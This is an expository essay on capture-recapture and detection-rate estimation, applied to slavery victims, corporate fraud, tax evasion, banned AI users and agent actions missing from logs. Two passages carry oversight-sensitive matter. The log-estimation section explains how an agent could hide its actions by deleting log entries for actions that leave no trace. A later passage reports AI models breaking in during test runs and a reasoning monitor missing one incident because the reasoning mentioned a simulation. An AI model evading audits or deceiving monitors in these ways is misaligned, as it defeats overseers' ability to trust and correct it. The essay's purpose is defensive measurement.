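An AI company could apply the same method to users it bans who return under new accounts. It would count each ban as a capture, and f₁ and f₂ would have to be the numbers of people, not accounts, it had banned once and twice.

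The police can recognise someone they have arrested before by name or fingerprints, but a company often can't recognise a banned user, who will probably return with a new name, email address and payment card. The DNA database is a better comparison. It works for unidentified people because DNA stays the same from one crime to the next and differs between people. A company would need an equivalent, such as a reused device, a distinctive piece of software or a server the user keeps going back to. Each of these is weaker evidence of identity than DNA, because a careful user can change it and several users can share it.

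Errors in linking have a large effect. Suppose the true figures are again 900 people banned once and 60 banned twice.

| What happens | Recorded as banned once | Recorded as banned twice | Chao's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company links everyone correctly | 900 | 60 | 7,710 |
| It recognises only half of those who return | 960 | 30 | 16,350 |
| It wrongly links 20 pairs of different people | 860 | 80 | 5,560 |

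In the second row, the company records each of the 30 people it fails to recognise as two different people. This doubles the estimate, and the figure is no longer a minimum. The third row shows that even 20 false links can remove more than a quarter of the total. Relay services that pass on many customers' requests would produce such links.

The company could measure how often it misses a link by planting accounts, as DISA planted attacks. Its testers would get themselves banned, return under new identities with varying care, and see how often investigators connected the accounts once both had been banned. If investigators connected half of them, the company could roughly double its count of repeat bans and reduce its count of single bans to match. To measure false links, it could check a sample by hand, or have testers who don't know each other use the same relay.

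The estimate also depends on how many banned users try to return. A ban is meant to make people leave, and some will move to another company's model or to one they can run privately. If only half try again, the estimate roughly doubles, as it did when half of the offenders gave up after their first arrest. Other companies might be able to help by reporting how many of the same people they later banned.

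Investigators who have banned someone will naturally search for that person's other accounts, and any account they find this way is not an independent capture. Counting it would make detection look better than it is and make the estimate of uncaught offenders too low. The company should therefore count a repeat ban only if it would have found the new account without knowing about the old one, and check for links between accounts afterwards.

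Even if a company could always tell when two captures were of the same attacker, it would learn little from catching only a few capable attackers about how many there are. Suppose it catches two in a year and they are different people. If all capable attackers are equally easy to catch, the chance of this is 75% with four of them and 99.5% with 200, so the result is only weak evidence for 200 over four. With 200, the company would need about 20 captures before it could expect to catch any of them twice.

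Catching the same attacker twice would be much stronger evidence that there are few attackers, because it is 50 times as likely with four attackers as with 200. But this holds only if the attackers are about equally easy to catch. One careless attacker among 200 could be caught twice while the other 199 went unnoticed.

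## Overlapping lists: modern slavery in Britain and missing entries in AI agents' logs

An AI company that catches only a few capable attackers a year will rarely catch the same one twice, but another organisation may catch it too. A second AI company might ban the same group, or a security firm might find it while investigating a break-in. If two organisations keep separate lists of the attackers they have found, an analyst can use the overlap to estimate how many attackers are on neither list.

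Suppose the first list has n₁ names and the second has n₂, with m names on both. If the lists are independent, the first should cover about the same share of the second (m / n₂) as of the whole population (n₁ / N). Solving for N gives

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014) gives the example of a pond where someone marks 100 fish. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, the pond holds about 500.

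This formula tends to give too high an answer when m is small, and no answer when m is zero. Douglas Chapman published a correction in 1951:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the pond it gives 485 instead of 500. If only two of the second hundred fish had marks, it would give about 3,400 instead of 5,000.

Chapman's formula corrects for small numbers but not for dependence between the lists. The usual measure of dependence is the odds ratio θ, which is the odds of being on the second list for someone on the first, divided by the odds for someone not on the first. The true number on neither list is θ times the number the simple formula gives. In the pond, the simple formula gives 320 uncaught fish. If marked fish are sluggish, and so easier to catch again, and θ is 2, the real number is 640 and the pond holds 820 fish in total.

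### Counting victims of modern slavery

Modern slavery includes forced labour, sexual exploitation and other situations that people cannot leave because of threats, violence or deception. Silverman was chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, when he estimated the number of victims in the UK. The National Crime Agency had collected reports of 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Silverman sorted them into six lists by the type of organisation that had reported them. He then merged the agency's own list with the police list, which hardly changed the estimate.

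Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, and seven were on three or more. Applying the simple formula to pairs of Silverman's lists gives wildly different totals:

| Pair of lists | Number on each | On both | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities, charities | 94 and 567 | 18 | 3,000 |
| Local authorities, police | 94 and 1,169 | 21 | 5,200 |
| Charities, police | 567 and 1,169 | 68 | 9,700 |
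| Police, government agencies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,600 |
| Charities, government agencies | 567 and 807 | 25 | 18,300 |
| Charities, general public | 567 and 336 | 1 | 190,500 |

Silverman suggests reasons for the dependence between lists. Local authorities may refer victims to charities and the police, especially when the victims are children, who do not have to consent to a referral. These referrals increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Some charities are reluctant to share information with the government, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Reports from the public often lack the details needed to match them to other records, so poor matching may partly explain why the last row has only one match.

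### Combining several lists

A log-linear model uses all the lists at once and allows for dependence between them. For each combination of lists, it predicts how many people are on exactly those lists and no others:

log(expected number) = μ + Σ αᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ

The first sum has one term for each list in the combination, reflecting that list's size. The second has one term, called an interaction, for each pair of those lists. The interaction βᵢⱼ is the logarithm of the odds ratio between lists i and j, so it is zero if they are independent. Both sums are empty for people on no list, so the model estimates their number as e^μ.

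Silverman started with no interactions and kept adding whichever one most improved the fit, ending with six of the ten possible pairs. The strongest positive link was between local authorities and charities, with a β of 1.52, so being on one of those lists multiplied the odds of being on the other by about 4.6. The model's μ was 9.056, which gives an estimate of about 8,570 victims on no list and 11,300 in total. The 95% interval was 9,918 to 13,046, and the government published the result as 10,000 to 13,000. By this estimate, the National Crime Agency knew of about a quarter of the victims.

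### The assumption that nobody can test

With three lists, there are seven combinations that an analyst can count and an eighth, people on no list, that the analyst has to estimate. The model above has seven terms, so fitting it uses all seven counts. To estimate the eighth, the analyst has to assume that there is no three-way interaction, meaning that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same among people on the third list as among people not on it. Checking this assumption would require knowing how many people are on no list.

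Silverman's counts for local authorities, charities and the police illustrate this. Of the 94 victims known to local authorities, two were also known to both charities and the police, 16 to charities but not the police, 19 to the police but not charities, and 57 to neither. The odds ratio between the charity and police lists is therefore (2 × 57) / (16 × 19), or 0.375. Among victims not known to local authorities, 66 were on both of the other lists, 483 only on the charity list and 1,082 only on the police list. If the odds ratio is the same in this group, the number on neither list is 0.375 × 483 × 1,082 / 66, or about 2,970, and the total for the UK is about 4,700.

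This estimate depends on just two people, and if one of the 19 victims known only to the police had also been known to a charity, the total would be about 6,400. The assumption is also open to doubt because agencies can refer children to one another without consent. If local authorities' cases include many children, the police and charity lists may overlap more among those cases than among others.

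With five lists, only the interaction among all five is impossible to test. Silverman left out the three-way and four-way interactions as well. The data contain some information about those, but only seven people were on three or more lists, which is too few to estimate these interactions well.

### Critics and defenders of the estimate

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that Silverman had used the same data to choose his model and to calculate the interval, but had calculated the interval as though he already knew the right model. Whitehead gave details in the discussion published with Silverman (2020), *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*. The critics simulated 10,000 data sets in which 8,400 victims were on no list. Silverman's procedure estimated 12,200 on average, and its 95% intervals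 contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Keeping all ten pairs in the model raised this to 94.4%, but with the real data this model gave a range of 6,200 to 20,800 victims in total.

They also simulated data with three-way interactions and 600 victims on no list. Silverman's procedure put the number at 12,800 on average, and none of its intervals contained the true number. This case is extreme, because the authorities would already know of more than 80% of victims. A better argument against the published interval is a rival model of the real data, presented in Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues' *Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020). The model includes two three-way interactions and gives an estimate of 5,552 victims, about half of Silverman's figure. It scores better than Silverman's model on one standard criterion for choosing between models and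 worse on another.

The response was to a letter by Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020), *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to Whitehead and colleagues, the letter argued that the simulations should have assumed no effect for the four pairs that Silverman had dropped. This defence is weak because an analyst does not know in advance which pairs have no effect.

Chan, Silverman and Vincent had a better answer to the first objection. They used the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of model, on many random resamples of the data. This widened the interval only to 9,300–14,300. In their own simulation, the original kind of interval contained the true value 61.4% of the time and the bootstrapped kind 90%. However, the bootstrap does not help with the missing three-way interactions, because every repeat of the analysis leaves them out.

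Silverman also replied that it is better to attempt an answer and state its assumptions than to count only known victims. The number of known victims, which his critics would rather track, can rise simply because detection improves. Silverman had found, though, that the estimates could be unstable. In Dutch data on 8,234 known victims, merging the two smallest of six lists more than doubled the estimate.

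Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tried to test the method against known totals. For example, British local authorities knew of 94 victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists, and Binette and Steorts used only those 40 to estimate the total of 94. They did the same with other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The bootstrap method's intervals contained the right answer 90% of the time, and its estimates were typically about 14% too low. Binette and Steorts called the results highly encouraging, but everyone in these tests had already come to the attention of at least one organisation, so the tests do not show how well the method works for people who avoid every organisation's attention.

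They also found that the British estimate depended heavily on how much evidence the bootstrap method requires before it adds an interaction. A common threshold gave an interval of 10,000 to 15,000, while a very slightly stricter one gave 10,000 to 30,000.

Binette and Steorts derived a formula for the error caused by the untestable assumption. For a large population, the relative error in the estimated total is

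p₀ · (e^γ − 1)

Here p₀ is the share of the population on no list, and γ measures how far the assumption is from the truth, with γ = 0 if it holds. In effect, the method's estimate of the number of people on no list is the true number multiplied by e^γ. If e^γ were a half, Britain would have had about 19,900 victims instead of the estimated 11,300, and if it were two, about 7,000. No one can tell from the data which of these figures is right.

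The evidence supports the claim that Britain had several times as many potential victims as the authorities knew about, but an interval of 10,000 to 13,000 is much too narrow. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended not repeating the method, citing changes in some data sources, its dependence on administrative data and problems with the statistical model. The estimate also counts potential victims, and Sheila Bird noted in the 2019 discussion of Silverman's paper that only 55% of them are eventually confirmed.

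### Counting actions missing from an AI agent's logs

The dispute is hard to settle with data on slavery victims because nobody knows their true number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a population of known size. Auditors rely on logs of what an AI agent does, but logging systems sometimes lose records. Theodoro estimated how many actions were missing from every one of an agent's logs and compared the estimate with a complete ledger kept separately.

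The main experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents. Each run took about two minutes and included 316 to 353 actions. Three incomplete records covered these actions: a log from the program that sent each request, a log from the system that received it, and the end state, meaning the changes still visible when the run ended. The end state misses any action that a later one overwrote or undid. For 15 to 45 seconds of each run, Theodoro shut down the software that delivered both logs. On average, 6.8% of actions did not appear in any of the three records.

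Because the two logs lost records at the same time, Theodoro combined them into one list and used the end state as the other. The estimate is the simple two-list formula in another form:

actions in no record = (in the logs only) × (in the end state only) / (in both)

The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). The typical error was about four actions. An ordinary interval around Chapman's estimate contained the true total in only 250 of those runs (90%), because it did not allow for differences between sessions.

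Theodoro planned 300 runs and discarded 23 for technical faults. If those 23 count as failures, the interval was right in 269 of 300 runs, or just under 90%, which is too close to Theodoro's 90% target to show that the method met it. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because most of the faults occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was low on battery, and the interval was right in 19 of the 20 discarded runs that left a full record.

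The end state was essential to the estimate. When Theodoro used the two logs as separate lists without the end state, the interval contained the truth in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The logs had lost many of the same records, so they overlapped heavily and appeared more complete than they were. The logs and the end state were close to independent. In half of the runs, the odds ratio needed to make the estimate exactly right was between 0.83 and 1.29. Silverman's model gave an odds ratio of 4.6 between the lists from British local authorities and charities.

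### When the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro deleted records by computer from complete logs to see what would break the method. The most worrying failure came when Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that were invisible in the end state. The share of intervals containing the true value fell to 18.7%, because the method undercounted the actions missing from the logs, which were now also harder than average to see in the end state. The intervals barely widened, and nothing else in the output suggested a problem.

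Losing records in blocks also made the intervals unreliable. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, 55.9% of intervals contained the true value. Treating each lost record as a separate piece of evidence made the intervals too narrow. In a repeat of this test, widening them to reflect the differences between sessions raised the figure to 95.2%.

Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

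| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No available counter numbers every action. If there is one, it gives the total directly. | In the main experiment, an estimate from gaps in the surviving request numbers was right in only 34 of 277 runs. |
| Analysts can match records of the same action exactly. | Matching actions by what they did gave 89.3% coverage in one setting and 40.1% in another. Exact matching gave about 95% in both. |
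| At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once. | Coverage was 75.9% when agents ran many actions through a script that the logs recorded as one entry. It was 33.5% to 61.0% when the logs listed each action but lost a script's entries together. |
| One of the records is of a different kind from the others. | The two logs alone were right in 10 of 277 runs. |
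| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that other record as the rest. | Coverage fell to 18.7% when they were less visible. |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks. | Coverage fell to 55.9% when it did not. |

An auditor has to check these conditions by examining how the system is built, because the estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold. The main experiment met them in a single setup, where nobody was trying to hide anything. An agent trying to hide its actions could break the fifth condition by deleting the log entries for exactly those actions that left no lasting trace.

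### Attackers reported by more than one company

Security companies often publish reports on the same threat groups, which are sets of attackers who appear to work together. Anthropic calls the Russian espionage group whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware GTG-20006. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state-backed group. The group also broke into companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that tried to infect their phones and computers. Microsoft had described this method, which it called CaptiveCrunch, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

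GTG-20006 therefore probably belongs on both companies' lists, but a mistaken match matters more when lists are short. Companies name groups differently and often match them by their methods, which different groups can share. Vincent, Sharifi Far and Papathomas (2020), in *Common methodological challenges encountered with multiple systems estimation studies*, warn that strict matching rules tend to miss true matches, while looser ones create false matches.

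Suppose one company has found 30 groups and another has found 20, with six on both lists. The simple formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 20 / 6, or 100 groups. The estimate rises to 120 if one of the six matches is wrong, and falls to about 86 if the companies have overlooked a seventh.

Now suppose that three of the six shared groups reached the second list only because the first company sent a tip. Without the tips, the second company would have found 17 groups, three of them also on the first list. The estimated total would then be 30 × 17 / 3, or 170. The companies have found 44 groups between them either way, but the estimated number that both missed rises from 56 to 126.

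Tips help defence because the second company can remove attackers it would otherwise have missed, but they also make the overlap larger than it would be by chance. An analyst who does not know about the tips will conclude that the two companies have found most of the groups, and this error grows as the companies cooperate more. Published reports have the same effect, as do government agencies that alert both companies to the same group. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It does not say in its account of GTG-20006 whether Microsoft's report or a tip helped it find the group, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic found it independently.

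Companies can keep sharing intelligence and still get a usable estimate if they record who found each group first. For each group, a company should note when it first had evidence, whether the evidence came from its own monitoring, a tip or a published report, and who supplied any tip. An analyst would then count a group as shared only if both companies had found it independently. This rule applies to tips in either direction, since each company will have sent some to the other.

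Removing every group that came from a tip can push the estimate too high, because the second company might have found some of them anyway. If it would have found one of the three, the lists would have 30 and 18 groups with four shared, and the estimate would be 135. The company can check whether its own systems had raised an alert about a group before the tip arrived. If they had, and analysts would have followed up the alert, the group should count as an independent find.

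These estimates are very uncertain because the numbers are small. Chapman's formula gives 92 groups for the original lists, with a rough 95% range of 46 to 138 from the standard formula for its error. After removing the tips, it gives about 139, with a range of 44 to 239, where 44 is the number of groups already found. Adding a third company's list and fitting a log-linear model would probably not help much, because with so few groups, hardly any would be on all three lists.

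Some dependence between the lists would remain even if companies never shared anything. A group that uses only one company's AI model cannot appear on another company's list, just as a man cannot appear on the list of a shelter for women. This reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. But if a group moves to a second company's model after the first bans it, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low.

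Two AI companies may also miss the same attackers. If both look for openly malicious requests, an attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking pieces can escape both, much as a single outage removed records from both of Theodoro's logs. It would be better to compare an AI company's list of banned groups with a list of break-ins investigated for victims, which depends on what happened in the victims' networks rather than on what the attacker typed into a model. The same people could still be missing from both lists, because an attacker who is careful with an AI model is probably careful inside a victim's network too. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, like the one from repeat arrests.

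## Corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen: using a change in scrutiny

To estimate how many offenders normal scrutiny misses, an analyst needs a case where scrutiny rose for a reason unrelated to guilt. If investigators look harder at such a group and find three times as many offenders as usual, they were probably missing at least two thirds of them before. Investigators usually look harder at people they already suspect, though, and would find more offenders in that group even under normal scrutiny.

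The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 brought closer scrutiny to its former clients. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who did not want to be responsible for missing another Enron. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also searching these companies for scandals. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

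### From two discovery rates to an upper limit

Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d₀ the chance that a fraud comes to light under normal scrutiny, and d₁ the chance under close scrutiny. The shares of companies exposed for fraud in the two groups are then

r₀ = f · d₀ and r₁ = f · d₁

If fraud was equally common in both groups, f cancels when one rate is divided by the other:

r₀ / r₁ = d₀ / d₁

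The detection rate under close scrutiny, d₁, can't exceed 1, so the normal detection rate, d₀, can't exceed r₀ / r₁. If close scrutiny found 80% of frauds and the ratio was 0.33, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26%.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse when these frauds began, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. The counts in the table were calculated from the study's totals and ratios for four kinds of case.

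| Kind of case | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Enforcement notices from the financial regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

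Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not other kinds of deceit. The lawsuits include one against the auction house Sotheby's for failing to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on price-fixing. Combining the first two rows gives a ratio of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so at most about one fraud in three normally comes to light.

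In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33, the detection rate for accounting cases, gives the study's main result, that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud each year (interval 7% to 14%). This step applies the accounting rate to every kind of securities fraud. The lawsuits' own ratio of 0.47 would give 7%, which is probably too low because the new auditors would have missed many frauds unrelated to accounts. But the detection rate for those frauds may not be 0.33 either. In a draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that one fraud in four came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

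### Were Andersen's clients worse?

If Andersen's clients had been three times as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the ratio would have been 0.33 even if fraud was equally likely to be detected in both groups. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared the two groups in 1998–2000, before the scandal. Regulators issued notices about 3.5% of Andersen's clients and 4.6% of other companies, while 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of other companies faced lawsuits. Andersen's clients had corrected their accounts slightly more often (16.4% against 13.7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

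These comparisons count only frauds that were discovered. If Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients could have had more fraud but the same number of discoveries. Better evidence comes from two formulas that detect signs of manipulation in a company's published accounts, whether or not anyone has caught it. One formula put 59% of Andersen's clients above its warning level, compared with 62% of other companies. The other put 32% of Andersen's clients above its warning level, compared with 41% of other companies. But these formulas can detect only the patterns their designers knew about.

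Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra attention should have faded. The ratio was 0.98 for regulators' notices and 1.12 for corrected accounts, close to the 1 expected if the two groups were alike. These results also count against the idea that the new auditors had merely found frauds sooner, since former Andersen clients would then have had fewer left to find. The check is less reassuring for lawsuits, where the ratio was 0.63. With only 53 cases, that is statistically compatible with no difference, but not far from the 0.47 of the earlier period.

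The mix of industries is a bigger problem for the frauds exposed by auditors. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, that ratio doubled from 0.29 to 0.59. The published figures imply that four of the seven frauds among Andersen's clients were in this sector, compared with one of the 14 among other companies. Telecoms had its own scandals at the time, most notably WorldCom's. The ratio for corrected accounts is based on 168 cases and rose only from 0.34 to 0.36, so it is the main evidence. Leaving out Texas, where Enron and Andersen's most criticised office were based, made little difference to either ratio.

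New auditors could also choose which Andersen clients to accept. Dyck and colleagues cite research by Krishnan and colleagues, which found that the four largest remaining firms warned of possible bankruptcy for 5.6% of large former Andersen clients and 2.3% of other large companies. The pattern was reversed for small companies, probably because the big firms accepted only Andersen's soundest small clients. Among small companies with any auditor, Dyck and colleagues found a ratio of 0.42 for corrected accounts, close to the figure for large companies.

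### When looking harder produces accusations

Some objections, if correct, mean that fraud is more common than the study estimates. Enron made auditors everywhere more careful, so "normal" scrutiny in 2002 was closer than usual. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients also kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm and had less reason to expose old mistakes. Both effects push the ratio up, so it remains an upper limit.

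The ratio stops being an upper limit if close scrutiny produces false accusations. All the frauds in the study are alleged, because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent. An auditor who takes over from a disgraced firm loses nothing by correcting a predecessor's debatable judgement, and might have accepted the same judgement at one of its existing clients. If a third of the 51 corrections at former Andersen clients were like this, the ratio would rise from 0.34 to 0.51. An AI company that tells its analysts to look harder at some accounts has the same problem, since they may ban more honest security researchers as well as more attackers. The evidence in every case should be judged by someone who does not know which accounts got the closer review.

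Other methods give much higher figures. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 22.3% of listed companies misrepresent their finances, using a statistical model trained on enforcement cases. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models chief executives' decisions to break accounting rules. According to Dyck and colleagues, it estimates that 73% of them do so and that only 6% of cases are detected. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since not every broken accounting rule amounts to securities fraud, and Dyck and colleagues' own estimate for misreported accounts is 41%. Zakolyukina also has to assume how executives weigh the risks in order to estimate the true rate from the observed 4%, an assumption the Andersen study doesn't need.

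### Random audits and the evasion they miss

Tax authorities can make a similar comparison without an event like Andersen's collapse. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally audits tax returns that look suspicious, so unaudited returns should contain less evasion than audited ones, according to B. Erard & Associates, a firm that has worked on the problem for the IRS. To find out how much less, the IRS also audits people at random. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) gives the IRS's estimate that individuals underreported their tax by $278 billion a year in 2014–2016, or 16.7% of what they owed.

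Choosing tax returns at random removes bias in who gets audited, but auditors can still miss evasion. In a 1976 study, IRS examiners rechecked returns that colleagues had already audited, using records that auditors did not normally see, and found considerable additional evasion. Based on this and other studies, the IRS multiplied the evasion its audits found by between 1 and 3.28, depending on the type of income or deduction.

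Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, estimated the missing part from the audits themselves, a method called detection-controlled estimation. It fits two equations together, one for how much a taxpayer evades and one for how much of that the examiner finds. A clean audit can then have two explanations:

P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) · P(missed, given evasion)

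Detection rates can be estimated from differences between examiners. Suppose one examiner finds evasion on 30% of returns and another finds it on 15% of very similar returns. By the same reasoning as in the Andersen study, the second examiner catches at most half of evaders. For each of two years, Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each of the 43 examiners with at least 15 audits in the data, allowing for examiners finding only part of the evasion on a return. On average, examiners found about half of the evasion. Total evasion was an estimated 1.94 times the detected amount in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, with 90% intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

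Feinstein's estimate of unpaid tax in 1987, $83.7 billion, was close to the IRS's $84.9 billion, which is encouraging because the methods differ. But comparing examiners shows only their relative skill, so the estimate of how much the best ones miss depends on the model's assumptions. Feinstein shows that in one version of the model, the audits determine only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate, as with the counts of attackers in the first section. The model also estimated that examiners were worse at finding exaggerated deductions than hidden income, which looks wrong because deductions leave a paper trail.

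Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners and using their results as a benchmark for the other examiners. Feinstein (2004) later used a calibration sample from the IRS's newer random audits in the model. An AI company could do this by having its best investigators re-examine a random sample of accounts that other analysts had cleared.

Random audits are worst at detecting skilled evaders. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) compared random audits from 2006–2013 with other enforcement data, including investigations of offshore bank accounts. They found that the random audits had missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and certain private businesses. According to Deloitte's *IRS random audits underestimate noncompliance among high-income taxpayers, new report says*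 (2021), the audits were well designed to detect common evasion, such as unreported self-employment income. A multiplier of two may be about right for common evasion but far too low for sophisticated evasion.

### Why rare attackers defeat random audits

Even a perfect audit is of little use if the sample contains nobody worth finding. If a share p of accounts belong to capable attackers, the chance that n randomly chosen accounts include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

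p ≈ 3 / n

An auditor who finds no fraud in n cases can be 95% confident that the true share of fraudulent cases is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

The IRS planned to audit about 13,000 randomly chosen people from October 2007, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007). If none of them had used a particular rare scheme, the IRS could have concluded only that fewer than about 1 in 4,300 taxpayers did. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have needed 300,000 full audits. This assumes that an audit always recognises the scheme. If an audit recognises it with probability d, the limit after n audits is 3 / (n · d), so at d = 10% the IRS would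 have needed three million audits.

An AI company can expect to find more attackers in a review of the same size if it samples more heavily where attackers are likely to be. Suppose it has 10 million accounts and 100 capable attackers, 90 of them among the 50,000 accounts that do security work (all invented figures). A random review of 3,000 of all 10 million accounts would include 0.03 attackers on average. A random review of 3,000 of the 50,000 would include about five, and each one found would represent about 17 attackers in that group. The review would miss the other ten attackers, who may well be the most careful, since a careful attacker would avoid looking like someone who does security work.

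A company could also recreate the Andersen experiment by taking every account with a weak warning sign and randomly assigning half to its normal review and half to a much closer one. The two groups would then contain the same number of attackers on average. If the normal review found 10 attackers and the closer one found 30, the company could estimate that its normal review catches at most about a third of attackers, with a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.15 to 0.70. If it counted only capable attackers and found 2 and 6, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.03 to 1.9, so the experiment could not establish that the closer review was better.

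### Running a new detector over old logs

A company that stores its logs can scrutinize past activity more closely when it builds a better detector. It can run the old and new detectors over the same two periods and compare the results. In this invented example, the company used the old detector in the first half of a year and the new one in the second.

| | Attackers in the first half | Attackers in the second half |
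|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 40 | 50 |
| New detector | 80 | 100 |

The company would publish counts of 40 and then 100, a 2.5-fold rise. On the first half's logs, the new detector finds 80 attackers, twice as many as the old one did. Its count rises by a quarter, to 100, in the second half. The 2.5-fold rise is therefore a doubling from better detection multiplied by a 1.25-fold increase in attackers. The old detector also found at most 50% of the attackers in the first half, because there were at least 80. If the new detector had missed ten of the 40 that the old one caught, there would have been at least 90 attackers, and the old detector would have found at most 44% of them.

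The division works only if the new detector is equally good on both periods. Its developers probably built it around recent attacks, which makes it worse at recognising older ones and exaggerates the growth in attackers. Comparing the rows gives some warning of this. If the old detector had found 30 attackers in the second half instead of 50, that would mean either that attackers had learned to avoid it or that the new detector was tuned to the second half. The company should also judge both sets of alerts by the same standard before counting anyone as an attacker.

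This comparison is needed to explain why the share of riskier accounts rose from 33% to 56% among the 832 that Anthropic banned. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison, though both have reviewed old records.

The largest search for misuse followed a mistake that left Anthropic's filters for biological weapons off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of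 the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence that the contractors included few openly malicious users, but it leaves two gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a role in these exercises would have been enough. Such an attacker's requests would be among the 378 transcripts, of which staff read 30. By the rule of three, finding nothing in those 30 still allows a rate of up to about 10%, or more than 30 of the 378. The Next Web also mentions no check of transcripts that Claude had not flagged. Reading a few hundred of those at random would not help much, because finding nothing in 300 would still allow a rate of 1%. The exercises could serve as seeded test attacks, if Anthropic knows how many of them included requests for dangerous biological help.

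Anthropic also searched retrospectively, reviewing 141,006 test runs for break-ins by its own models. It then tested newer monitors on three of the incidents it had found. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those that check actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning referred to a simulation. Three known incidents are too few to give a detection rate, and both the search and the monitors may have missed other break-ins of the same kind.

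OpenAI has applied a new standard to one old case and reported the result. In June 2025 it banned the account of a user who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would now refer the account under its newer criteria. She added that OpenAI had found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system to detect banned users who return. OpenAI picked this case because of how it ended, so it doesn't show how many other old cases the new criteria would change. OpenAI could estimate that number by applying the criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025.

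### Logs that no longer exist

A company can search only the conversations it has kept. In the contractor case, the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters also turned off the filters' logging, and the later search was possible only because the raw transcripts survived. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days can run a new detector over only the last month, which is too short a period to compare one half-year with another.

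Keeping some logs longer than others can be worse than deleting them all on the same day. If a company stores flagged conversations for two years and the rest for a month, almost all the attackers left in its old logs will be ones the old detector caught. A new detector will find few others, so the old one will look nearly perfect.

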